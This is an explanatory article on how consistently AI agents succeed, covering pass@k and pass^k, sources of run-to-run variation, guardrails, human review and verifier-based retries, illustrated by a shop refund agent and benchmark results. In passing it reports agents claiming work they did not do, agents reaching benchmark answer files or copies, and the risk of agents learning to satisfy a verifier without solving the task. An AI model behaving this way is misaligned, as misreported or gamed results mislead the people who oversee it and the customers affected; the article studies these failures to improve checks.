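# Guardrails, human review and workflow constraints for AI agents that succeed often but not every time

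## Agents that can do a task but do not do it every time

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and search through documents. An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Builders therefore add checks, meaning anything that prevents, stops or repairs an agent's errors. Some checks limit what the agent can do, some are automatic rules that block single actions, and some require a person to approve the work. Every check has drawbacks and misses some errors, and its usefulness depends on how the agent tends to fail.

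### One agent, one refund

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent's language model receives the shop's refund policy, the customer's message and a list of five tools. The tools let it look up an order, check whether the order qualifies for a refund, pay a refund, grant store credit, or hand the conversation to an employee, which is called escalation.

A customer writes that the blender in order A173 arrived broken. The model produces a tool call, which is a request by the agent to outside software, written as a short piece of structured text that names the lookup tool and the order number. The software around the model executes the call and returns the record, which shows that the order was delivered nine days ago, cost $84 and was paid for by card. The model reads the record along with everything before it and produces the next step, which might be a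 question about whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. The customer answers, and the agent calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, then writes a confirmation. A run is one complete attempt of this kind, from the first message to the last.

The shop's records after the run show whether it succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In *τ-bench*, a test environment with simulated shop and airline customers, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) score a run mainly by comparing the final database with the single correct one. They acknowledge that an agent can pass by reaching the correct final state even if it never asks for the customer's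 confirmation, which the policy requires.

### Why the same task goes differently

Most of the variation that originates in the model itself comes from sampling. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

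Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for a support agent with four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating scores 1.35, asking a clarifying question scores 1.0 and denying the request scores −1.0. The standard conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. With these invented numbers, more than a third of runs would open with something other than the lookup. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the conversion, changes the spread: at 0.5 the lookup gets 86.9%, at 2.0 only 45.3%. (A real model spells out a tool's name over several tokens, so two runs part at the first token that differs.)

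Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, and the finished tool call determines what the agent reads next, so a small difference between runs can grow. This is often harmless, since an agent that asks a question before looking up the order may still pay the correct $84. The difference matters when it changes which tool the agent calls, the amount it pays, or its decision to stop.

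Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the most probable token every time, but runs on commercial services still differ. Computers store the numbers used to calculate token scores with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, can change the order in which the chip adds. The refund agent's request can therefore produce slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, and when two tokens nearly tie, that difference is enough to change which one the decoder picks.

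*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably changes those between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has more than one plausible continuation. Models that write out long reasoning before acting are especially exposed, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. Builders may also be unable to adjust the temperature. According to Anthropic's API *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

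The rest of the variation comes from outside the model. The order database times out in one run and responds in the next. A parcel that was in transit yesterday has arrived today. One customer gives the order number at once and another only after two questions. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws does not remove this variation, so a tester who wants a true repetition must also freeze the database, the clock and the tool results. Yao and colleagues do part of this by starting each run from the same data. A second language model plays the customer from a fixed instruction, written so that only one final database state is correct however the conversation goes. On this view, two runs are of the same task when the starting data, the customer's goal and the correct result are the same, even if the wording differs.

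### Two ways of counting success

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task. Programmers used it for code generation, where automatic tests can find the working program among several candidates. For work such as customer service, Yao and colleagues later proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the runs are independent. Then pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed, is *p*^*k*, and pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate runs three times, so pass^3 is about 42%. The corresponding pass@3 is about 98%. The two measures are equal for one run, and the gap between them grows with each further run unless the agent always succeeds or always fails.

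For a set of tasks, one computes the measure for each task and then averages the results. Averaging the success rates first and then raising the average to a power can give a badly wrong answer. For example, imaginary agent A always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while imaginary agent B solves each of the ten 60% of the time. An ordinary benchmark gives both the same score because it reports the average success rate. Agent C in the table falls between these two cases.

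| Agent | Success rate on ten tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on six, 0% on four | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% on all ten | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| C | 100% on four, 50% on four, 0% on two | 60% | 79.8% | 40.2% |

For A, eight runs give the same result as one. For B, the chance of failing all eight runs is 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand, and the chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.6⁸, or about one in sixty. In the shop example, pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same broken blender all receive the correct refund.

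As *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent solves at least sometimes, and pass^k approaches the share that it always solves. The gap between them therefore approaches the share of mixed-outcome tasks, which the same agent solves in some runs and fails in others. Agent C has four such tasks in ten, and its gap at eight runs is already close to 40 points. A task that the agent solves 99% of the time takes far more runs to show up in the gap, because the agent still has about a 92% chance of solving it in all eight runs.

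In practice, evaluators don't know *p*, only how many runs succeeded. Yao and colleagues run each task *n* times and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in ten runs, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 16.7%. Cubing the observed 60% success rate would give 21.6%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

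### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do, and reliability is how dependably it does it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They treat reliability as independent of capability and divide it into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when the agent fails.

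By this definition, A is perfectly consistent even though it fails four tasks in ten, as would be an agent that failed every task. Pass^k falls both when an agent is erratic and when it cannot do the work, so judging reliability requires pass@k as well.

A is the easier case for the builder of the refund agent. Suppose the four tasks it always fails are all refunds on orders that the customer paid for with two cards. Testing reveals this pattern, and a rule can send such orders to an employee before the agent starts. The agent then handles the remaining requests without error. This works only if the rule can identify the requests that A will fail when they arrive. If A's failures depend on a detail that emerges halfway through the conversation, the builder is worse off, but still better off than with B.

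B's failures are not confined to one category of request, so a builder cannot prevent them by removing a category. Each request has a 40% risk of failure, even if B has just completed the same task correctly. The checks for B therefore have to come during or after the run. Unlike A, B benefits from retries. Its pass@8 of 99.9% means that eight attempts almost always include a correct one. To make use of this, a builder needs a verifier, an automatic test of whether a finished result is correct, and must also keep failed attempts from paying out money.

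Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post on the same research, suggest that consistency matters less for tools whose output a person reviews anyway. An agent that drafts refund decisions for an employee can be as erratic as agent B and still save time, if the employee spots the bad drafts. Consistency matters more if the same agent has direct access to the refund tool, because it can then issue a wrong refund before anyone checks it.

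### When each check acts

A workflow constraint limits which steps, tools, arguments or run lengths are possible. The builder puts it into the surrounding software before any run begins, and it holds in every run. If the refund tool accepts no amount above $100, the agent cannot pay $840 by misplacing a digit, whatever text the model produces. Writing the same limit into the policy document is much weaker, because a model that reads a rule may still fail to follow it. Yao and colleagues' environment has both kinds of rule. Its software returns an error if the agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the airline's baggage allowances exist only as text, so the agent has to enter the correct number of paid bags itself.

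A guardrail acts later, after the agent makes a tool call but before the call runs. It is an automatic rule or a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that inspects the action and allows or blocks it. For the blender refund, it might check the requested $84 against the order record and block the call if the shop has already refunded that order. The constraint would have allowed the call because $84 is within the $100 limit.

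Human review is a person's decision to approve, change or reject a plan, an action or a result. An employee may approve the agent's plan before it uses any tools, approve a single refund while the run is paused, or read through finished cases at the end of the day. The first two can stop a wrong payment, but the end-of-day review can only find it after it has been made, and the shop then has to get the money back.

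Two rates describe how well a check separates good actions or results from bad ones. Say the refund agent makes 1,000 refund calls, of which 50 are wrong, and a guardrail blocks 40 of the wrong ones. Its catch rate, the share of bad actions or results that a check stops, is 80%. If it also blocks 19 of the 950 correct calls, its false alarm rate, the share of good ones that it stops, is 2%. Even at that rate, nearly a third of the guardrail's stops (19 of 59) delay a refund that the customer was owed. This fraction grows as the agent's errors become rarer, even if neither rate changes.

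The harm from a missed error depends first on whether the action is reversible, meaning that its effects can be undone easily. For example, an employee can cancel unspent store credit with a few clicks. A payment that has reached a customer's bank account is usually irreversible, because the shop must ask for the money back and the customer may refuse. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A builder can check many reversible actions after the run, and accept some delay to check irreversible ones before they happen.

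## Measuring how consistently agents succeed

### How τ-bench scores a run

τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, simulates an online shop and an airline. The shop has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its agent can call 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The airline has 50 tasks and more complicated rules, such as baggage allowances that depend on the passenger's membership tier and cabin.

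A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

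A run of this task goes as follows.

1. The software loads a fresh copy of the database and gives the agent the shop's policy document and descriptions of the tools.
2. The customer model writes an opening request. It receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls.
3. The agent replies or calls a tool, and continues until the customer model ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions.
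4. The software compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for any figures that the customer asked for.

The run passes only if the database matches the correct one and the agent has told Mei Davis the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the correct database contains a single change, the return of the water bottle with a refund to her credit card. The agent can look up any information along the way.

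Yao and colleagues wanted each shop task to have only one correct ending, so they ran each one more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved, and rewrote instructions that left the customer a choice. In the main tests they set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so some of the inconsistency they measured comes from variation in the customer's wording.

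### From a handful of runs to pass^k

If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k (the share of groups of *k* runs that contain only successes) is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, every run in a given group succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, so the fraction equals *p*^*k* on average. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), which subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures.

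Here is the calculation for four imaginary tasks with five runs each and *k* = 2, so each task has ten possible pairs of runs.

| Successes in five runs | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 4 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 7/10 |
| 0 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Mean | 42.5% | 67.5% |

The agent succeeded in 11 of the 20 runs, or 55%. Squaring that average would give a pass^2 of 30%, well below the correct 42.5%, because the successes cluster on some tasks. When *k* equals *n*, the formula gives 1 for a task with a perfect record and 0 for any other, so the mean is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

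### What an average leaves open

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, performed best of the twelve models Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. It succeeded in 61.2% of single runs on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%.

GPT-4o must have solved some shop tasks nearly every time and others much less often. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%, but the measured value was roughly twelve times that. In general, an agent with an average success rate of *a* can have any pass^k from *a*^*k*, when all tasks are equally hard, to *a*, when it solves each task either always or never. GPT-4o's pass^8 could have been anywhere from 2% to 61%, so the average alone gave very little information about its consistency.

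Two agents can have the same average success rate and the same pass^8 but differ in how many tasks they can solve at all. For example, an agent that always solves 25% of tasks and solves the rest 48% of the time has an average of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. An agent that always solves 22% of tasks, never solves another 22%, and solves the remaining 56% at a rate of 70% has the same two scores. The first agent would almost certainly solve any task at least once in eight attempts (its pass@8 is above 99%). The second agent's pass@8 would be only 78%, because retries don't help with the 22% of tasks it never solves. Distinguishing the two agents requires pass@k or the success rate on each task.

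### Repeated runs of newer models

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer from screenshots by clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The remaining 42% or so were mixed-outcome tasks. They also ran three models three times per task:

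| Model | One run | Cube of that rate | Measured pass^3 | pass^3 with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

All three lose between 9 and 15 points when they have to succeed three times instead of once. If attempts were independent, their scores would drop much further, to the cubes in the third column, so their failures also cluster on particular tasks.

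Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a broader test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other was a subset of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

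Their measure of outcome consistency for one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and they average it over tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The average is hard to interpret directly, but with five runs per task, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying the result by 0.625 gives the chance that two runs of the same task end differently.

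On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard for the study, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which means two runs of the same task disagree between 8% and 28% of the time. The most consistent agent has 79% accuracy. If it had a 79% chance of succeeding on every task, a third of its pairs of runs would disagree, but only 8% do. It is therefore much more like agent A, which always fails the same tasks, than like agent B, which can fail any of them. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, fails most tasks every time, so its consistency is 0.80, higher than that of an agent with 66.5% accuracy.

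Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought steadily higher accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Those gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where, according to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability rose less than accuracy partly because of how the overall reliability score is built. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability (which concerns the agent's stated confidence), and most models already score close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests. The average doesn't affect the separate finding on consistency, which is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

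### Why runs of the same task diverge

Sampling is the obvious explanation for inconsistent results, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested it on three smaller open models. They set the temperature to zero and used server software whose arithmetic does not change with batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Each model still solved more tasks in a single run than in all three runs. A fully deterministic agent on an unchanging desktop would score the same on both measures, so something outside the model must still have varied.

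Small changes on the screen can make an agent succeed less consistently. When the researchers changed the desktop's appearance in ways that had no bearing on the task, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by about four points, which could be due to chance, and Kimi's barely changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each task to state what the grading program would look for, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose by 12 points (last column of the table). An agent may interpret a vague request differently from one run to the next, but the grader accepts only one interpretation, so some of the original inconsistency came from the benchmark penalising reasonable readings. Real customers have no grading program to consult, so asking them to be more specific may not produce the full gain.

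In another experiment, agents that failed could try again up to five times. Some were told only that they had failed, while others received an explanation from a simulated user who could see the grader's results. With explanations, pass^3 reached 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. Without them, it was 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%. For GPT-5 and Claude, a single run with clear instructions did slightly better than up to five retries without explanations, but for Kimi the retries did much better.

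Agents also vary in the plan they choose. The researchers had a model compare successful and failed runs of each task and write a plan for later runs to follow. With the clearer instructions already in place, two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that the plans written for Claude were based on incomplete information, because Claude often works through code whose effects did not appear on the screen for the comparing model.

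### Reworded requests and broken tools

A customer who writes "my blender came smashed" wants the same refund as one who writes "item arrived damaged". Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents treat such requests alike by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of tool results, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For each type of change, they divided the agent's accuracy with the change by its accuracy under normal conditions and capped the result at 1.

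Most agents handled the failing tools and new formats well, and 11 of the 15 on the leaderboard score at least 0.97 for tool failures. Scores for paraphrases range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when only the wording changed. The losses were mostly on GAIA. The best models had little difficulty with rephrased airline requests, probably because the airline's tools leave only a few ways to act on a request, whereas a misread GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

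*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repetition, rewording and faults in one experiment. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o worked through 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each agent did every task twice at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without injected faults. Including a separate test of individual faults, there were 1,280 runs. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the heaviest rewording, which also added irrelevant details and had the customer correct themselves partway through.

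The evidence for Gupta's other comparisons is weaker. He reports that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that arrive too quickly, were the most damaging fault, but the success rate was only 2.5 percentage points lower than with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80. The gap between agent designs was clearer, though with so few faults it could also be chance. An agent designed to reflect on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 faults, while a simpler one recovered from 38 of 47. Gupta found faults more damaging than the Princeton group did, with success falling by 7.5 points for the simpler agent and 10 for the other. His models were older, and retrying could not fix some of his faults, such as a tool that returns out-of-date data.

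### Which errors change from run to run

It matters to the builder of the refund agent whether inconsistency affects the choice of tool or the details of the call. Yagubyan (2026) measured the two separately in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks (such as finding a contact and emailing them) ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

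To compare two runs, Yagubyan counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If the refund agent calls lookup, eligibility check and refund in one run but skips the check in the next, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. To compare the arguments of two calls, he divides the number of name-value pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs across both. Two refund calls for order A173, one for $84 and one for $48, share one of three distinct pairs and score 0.33.

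Average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The Princeton group compared sequences the same way on its own benchmarks and got scores from 0.58 to 0.78, as one might expect from longer tasks with more places to diverge. In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of first differences appeared in the first two steps. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered argument similarity from 0.72 to 0.52. This effect was larger than that of the choice of model, although only four tasks were vague.

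Yagubyan found that 90.2% of runs were correct when a model's tool sequences on a task were relatively stable, against 61.2% when they were less stable. Variation in arguments had no significant relation to success. He concludes that this variation is harmless because most of it is different search terms or email phrasing. However, his scoring favours this conclusion, because a run fails whenever the agent leaves out a required tool, while many arguments only need to match a loose pattern.

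His conclusion should not be applied to refunds. A different search term may find the same order, but refunding $48 instead of $84 is an error. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failed shop runs. In 55% of them, the agent used a wrong argument in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In one, it had to exchange a lamp for a less bright one and picked the wrong lamp from the inventory. In a quarter of the failures, the agent made a wrong decision, such as exchanging one item immediately when the policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the customer's second item could not be exchanged. In the remaining 19%, the agent completed only part of the request.

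The Princeton study supports this reading. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check the record of every τ-bench run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, and customers who talked the agent out of its rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

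To score safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 3% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.985. In a shop with 1,000 refunds a week, that high score would still mean 30 refunds with violations, and it does not show whether one of them was a catastrophe, so the researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score. A shop could use the same formula with its own dollar losses in place of the researchers' severity weights, which run from 0.25 to 1.

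### How far to trust the numbers

Some benchmark tasks contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025, including incorrect solutions and ambiguous instructions. If the benchmark's solution is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly every time may be marked as failing every time, which lowers both pass@k and pass^k and makes the agent look incapable. Ambiguous instructions can instead produce a mix of passes and failures on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models they tested were more accurate on the corrected set than on the full set, but only some were more consistent. The airline scores from 2024, including GPT-4o's 35.2%, predate this correction.

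GAIA had the opposite problem, because some agents could get the answers. A Princeton University group found that the folder available to the agent contained a file with the correct answer, and that agents browsing the web sometimes went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The group closed both routes before its final results. It also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. An earlier version gave a task zero unless all five runs ended the same way, so four successes out of five counted the same as three.

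A small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty, even when the answer key is right. An agent that succeeds at a task 55% of the time will pass five runs in a row about one time in twenty, so five passes don't show that an agent is reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. Yao and colleagues paid 61 cents a run for a shop task in 2024, and at that rate 300 runs of a single task would cost about $180.

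Repeating the same tasks does not make up for having too few of them. In a test of 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. If an agent always solves about three-quarters of them and never solves the rest, the 95% margin of error for its success rate on similar tasks is roughly 17 points either way, however often the tester repeats them. A builder with a fixed budget and little idea of what customers will ask should usually test more kinds of request before repeating each one dozens of times. Repetition becomes worthwhile for requests where an error would have serious consequences.

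Simulated customers are another way a benchmark differs from a real shop. In the lamp example, the customer model accepted the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features, although a person might have noticed. A person might also forget the order number, change their mind halfway through or ask for three things at once. Yao and colleagues suggest that a simulated customer's mistakes are realistic in their own way, since real customers make mistakes too, and that an agent should cope with both. This is fair, but nobody chose the simulated mistakes to match the frequency of real ones. A pass^8 of 25% in τ-bench is therefore good evidence that an agent is inconsistent, but it can't reliably predict how many real customers will get the wrong refund.

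### Does enough capability make consistency redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the difference between an agent like A and one like B matters as long as agents are imperfect. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would need no separate measures of reliability, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue against waiting for better models, saying that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will stay that way because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

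Accuracy is a good guide to consistency only when it is close to 100%. Under the limits on pass^k given above, an agent with 80% accuracy can have a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%. At 95% accuracy the range is 66% to 95%, and at 99% it is 92% to 99%.

The second part of the Princeton reply is less convincing for a shop than for a researcher. Researchers can always write a harder benchmark, but a shop's refund requests next year will be much like this year's. A better model could reach 99% on them, and the shop would then learn little from the difference between pass^1 and pass^8. It would still have ten wrong refunds in every thousand, and would need to know how large they are and whether a check can stop them.

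On harder tasks, the newest models' pass rates are still in the range where consistency has to be measured. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 18 simulated chips that they could operate but not look inside. The agent had six hours to experiment with the pins and build a circuit that behaved identically to the chip in every hidden test. It made two attempts at each chip with only anonymous pins, and two more with a description of what the chip and its pins were for. The last three columns follow from the reported pass rates.

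| Model and setting | Attempts passed, of 36 | Chips passed twice | Passed once | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no description | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, description | 16 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no description | 14 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, description | 14 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

These models are among the strongest available, but they passed fewer than half of their attempts. Most of the failures recurred on the same chips, and in each setting the agent passed once and failed once on only two of the 18 chips. If GPT-6 Astra had had the same one-in-three chance of passing every chip when it was given no description, about eight would have had mixed outcomes. Two attempts are too few to find every inconsistent task, since an agent with an even chance of passing gets the same result twice half the time. Rebuilding circuits is also very different from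 answering customers.

All four of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Ethernet chip scored above 99% on the hidden tests, but all four failed the same two cases, which Claude Opus 5.5 passed every time. Someone who knew about those two cases could test for them or give the chip to Claude Opus 5.5. On a chip for AI calculations, GPT-6 Astra made two attempts with the description and two without it. In each pair, one attempt passed all 138 cases and the other passed 133. Someone would have had to test each finished circuit, because choosing the right model in advance would not have been enough.

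## Second attempts, automatic verification and restarts

A builder who has a verifier to test finished work can have the agent try again when its first attempt fails. This is the most direct way to use an agent that succeeds only some of the time. For the refund agent, the procedure has four steps.

1. The agent handles the request from start to finish on a copy of the shop's data, so no money moves.
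2. The verifier examines the result and accepts or rejects it.
3. If the verifier accepts, the software applies the result to the real database and pays the customer.
4. If the verifier rejects, the software discards the result and starts a new run from the same data. After a fixed number of rejections, it escalates the request to an employee.

The agent's report that it has finished can't replace the second step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

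### What a verifier lets through

Let *p* be the agent's success rate on a task, *t* the share of correct results that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong results that it accepts. (The verifier's catch rate is then 1 − *f*, and its false alarm rate is 1 − *t*.) An attempt produces a correct, accepted result with probability *pt* and a wrong, accepted result with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the verifier rejects it. Among accepted results, the share that are correct is therefore

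*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose *p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10. One attempt gives a correct, accepted result 57% of the time and a wrong, accepted one 4% of the time, and the verifier rejects the other 39%. If the software allows three attempts, the verifier rejects all three with probability 0.39³, or 5.9%. The remaining 94.1% divides in the ratio 57 to 4, which gives 87.9% correct and accepted and 6.2% wrong but accepted.

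The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Retries raise the share of requests that the agent completes from 61% to 94%, but 93.4% of those are correct in either case. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that builders who retry a weak model to save money can't match a stronger model's accuracy, however many attempts they allow, if the stronger model is right more often in a single run than the weak model is among its accepted results.

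### Retries on tasks the agent cannot do

When *p* = 0, every accepted result is wrong. The same verifier accepts a wrong result 10% of the time if the agent gets one attempt, and 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³) if it gets three. Retries only do harm on such a task, because each one gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake.

The table compares this task with agents A and B from the first section. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task, while agent A always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four.

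| Agent or task | Attempts | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 57.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| B | 3 | 87.9% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| A | 1 | 57.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| A | 3 | 60.0% | 10.8% | 29.2% |
| A task with *p* = 0 | 1 | 0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| A task with *p* = 0 | 3 | 0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |

With one attempt, A and B look identical. Allowing three attempts raises B's share of correctly completed work by 31 percentage points, while A gains three points of correct work and almost seven points of errors. After A's first rejection, there is a 92% chance that A can never solve the task, so nearly all of its retries are futile.

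Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They had language models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests showed which accepted programs were correct. The share of wrong acceptances rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy problems within a few tries, leaving the hard ones. They then scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong acceptance. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong results.

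A builder can do the same calculation with money. An attempt is worth making if *pt* times the value of a correct result exceeds (1 − *p*)*f* times the cost of a wrong one. Suppose a correct automatic refund saves the shop $5 of an employee's time and a wrong one loses $84. Even for agent B, the expected saving per attempt is $2.85 and the expected loss is $3.36, so the shop would do better to give every request to the employee. If the verifier accepted 5% of wrong results instead of 10%, the shop would do better to let the agent try.

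The 27.1% figure assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the agent submits the same wrong refund three times to a fixed rule, the rule gives the same verdict each time and the risk stays at 10%. If the agent receives the reasons for each rejection, it may learn to satisfy the verifier without solving the task, and the risk could exceed 27.1%. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) raises this possibility but doesn't measure it. The paper also points out that published reliability figures usually omit the retry limit, although a system is much more likely to accept a wrong result if it allows ten attempts than if it allows one.

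A better verifier can't compensate for an agent that rarely fixes its errors. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a detector flagged 540 answers for a retry. About 88% of them were wrong, but the model corrected only about 12% of the wrong ones and spoiled some that had been right. No retry policy significantly improved on the model's first answers. With a perfect detector, the model would have corrected at most 58 more answers, while a model that fixed every wrong answer it retried would have corrected about 415 more.

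### Software tests as verifiers

Programmers have the most experience with automatic verification because they already write tests for their code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. For each report, an agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark runs the project's tests on the patched code.

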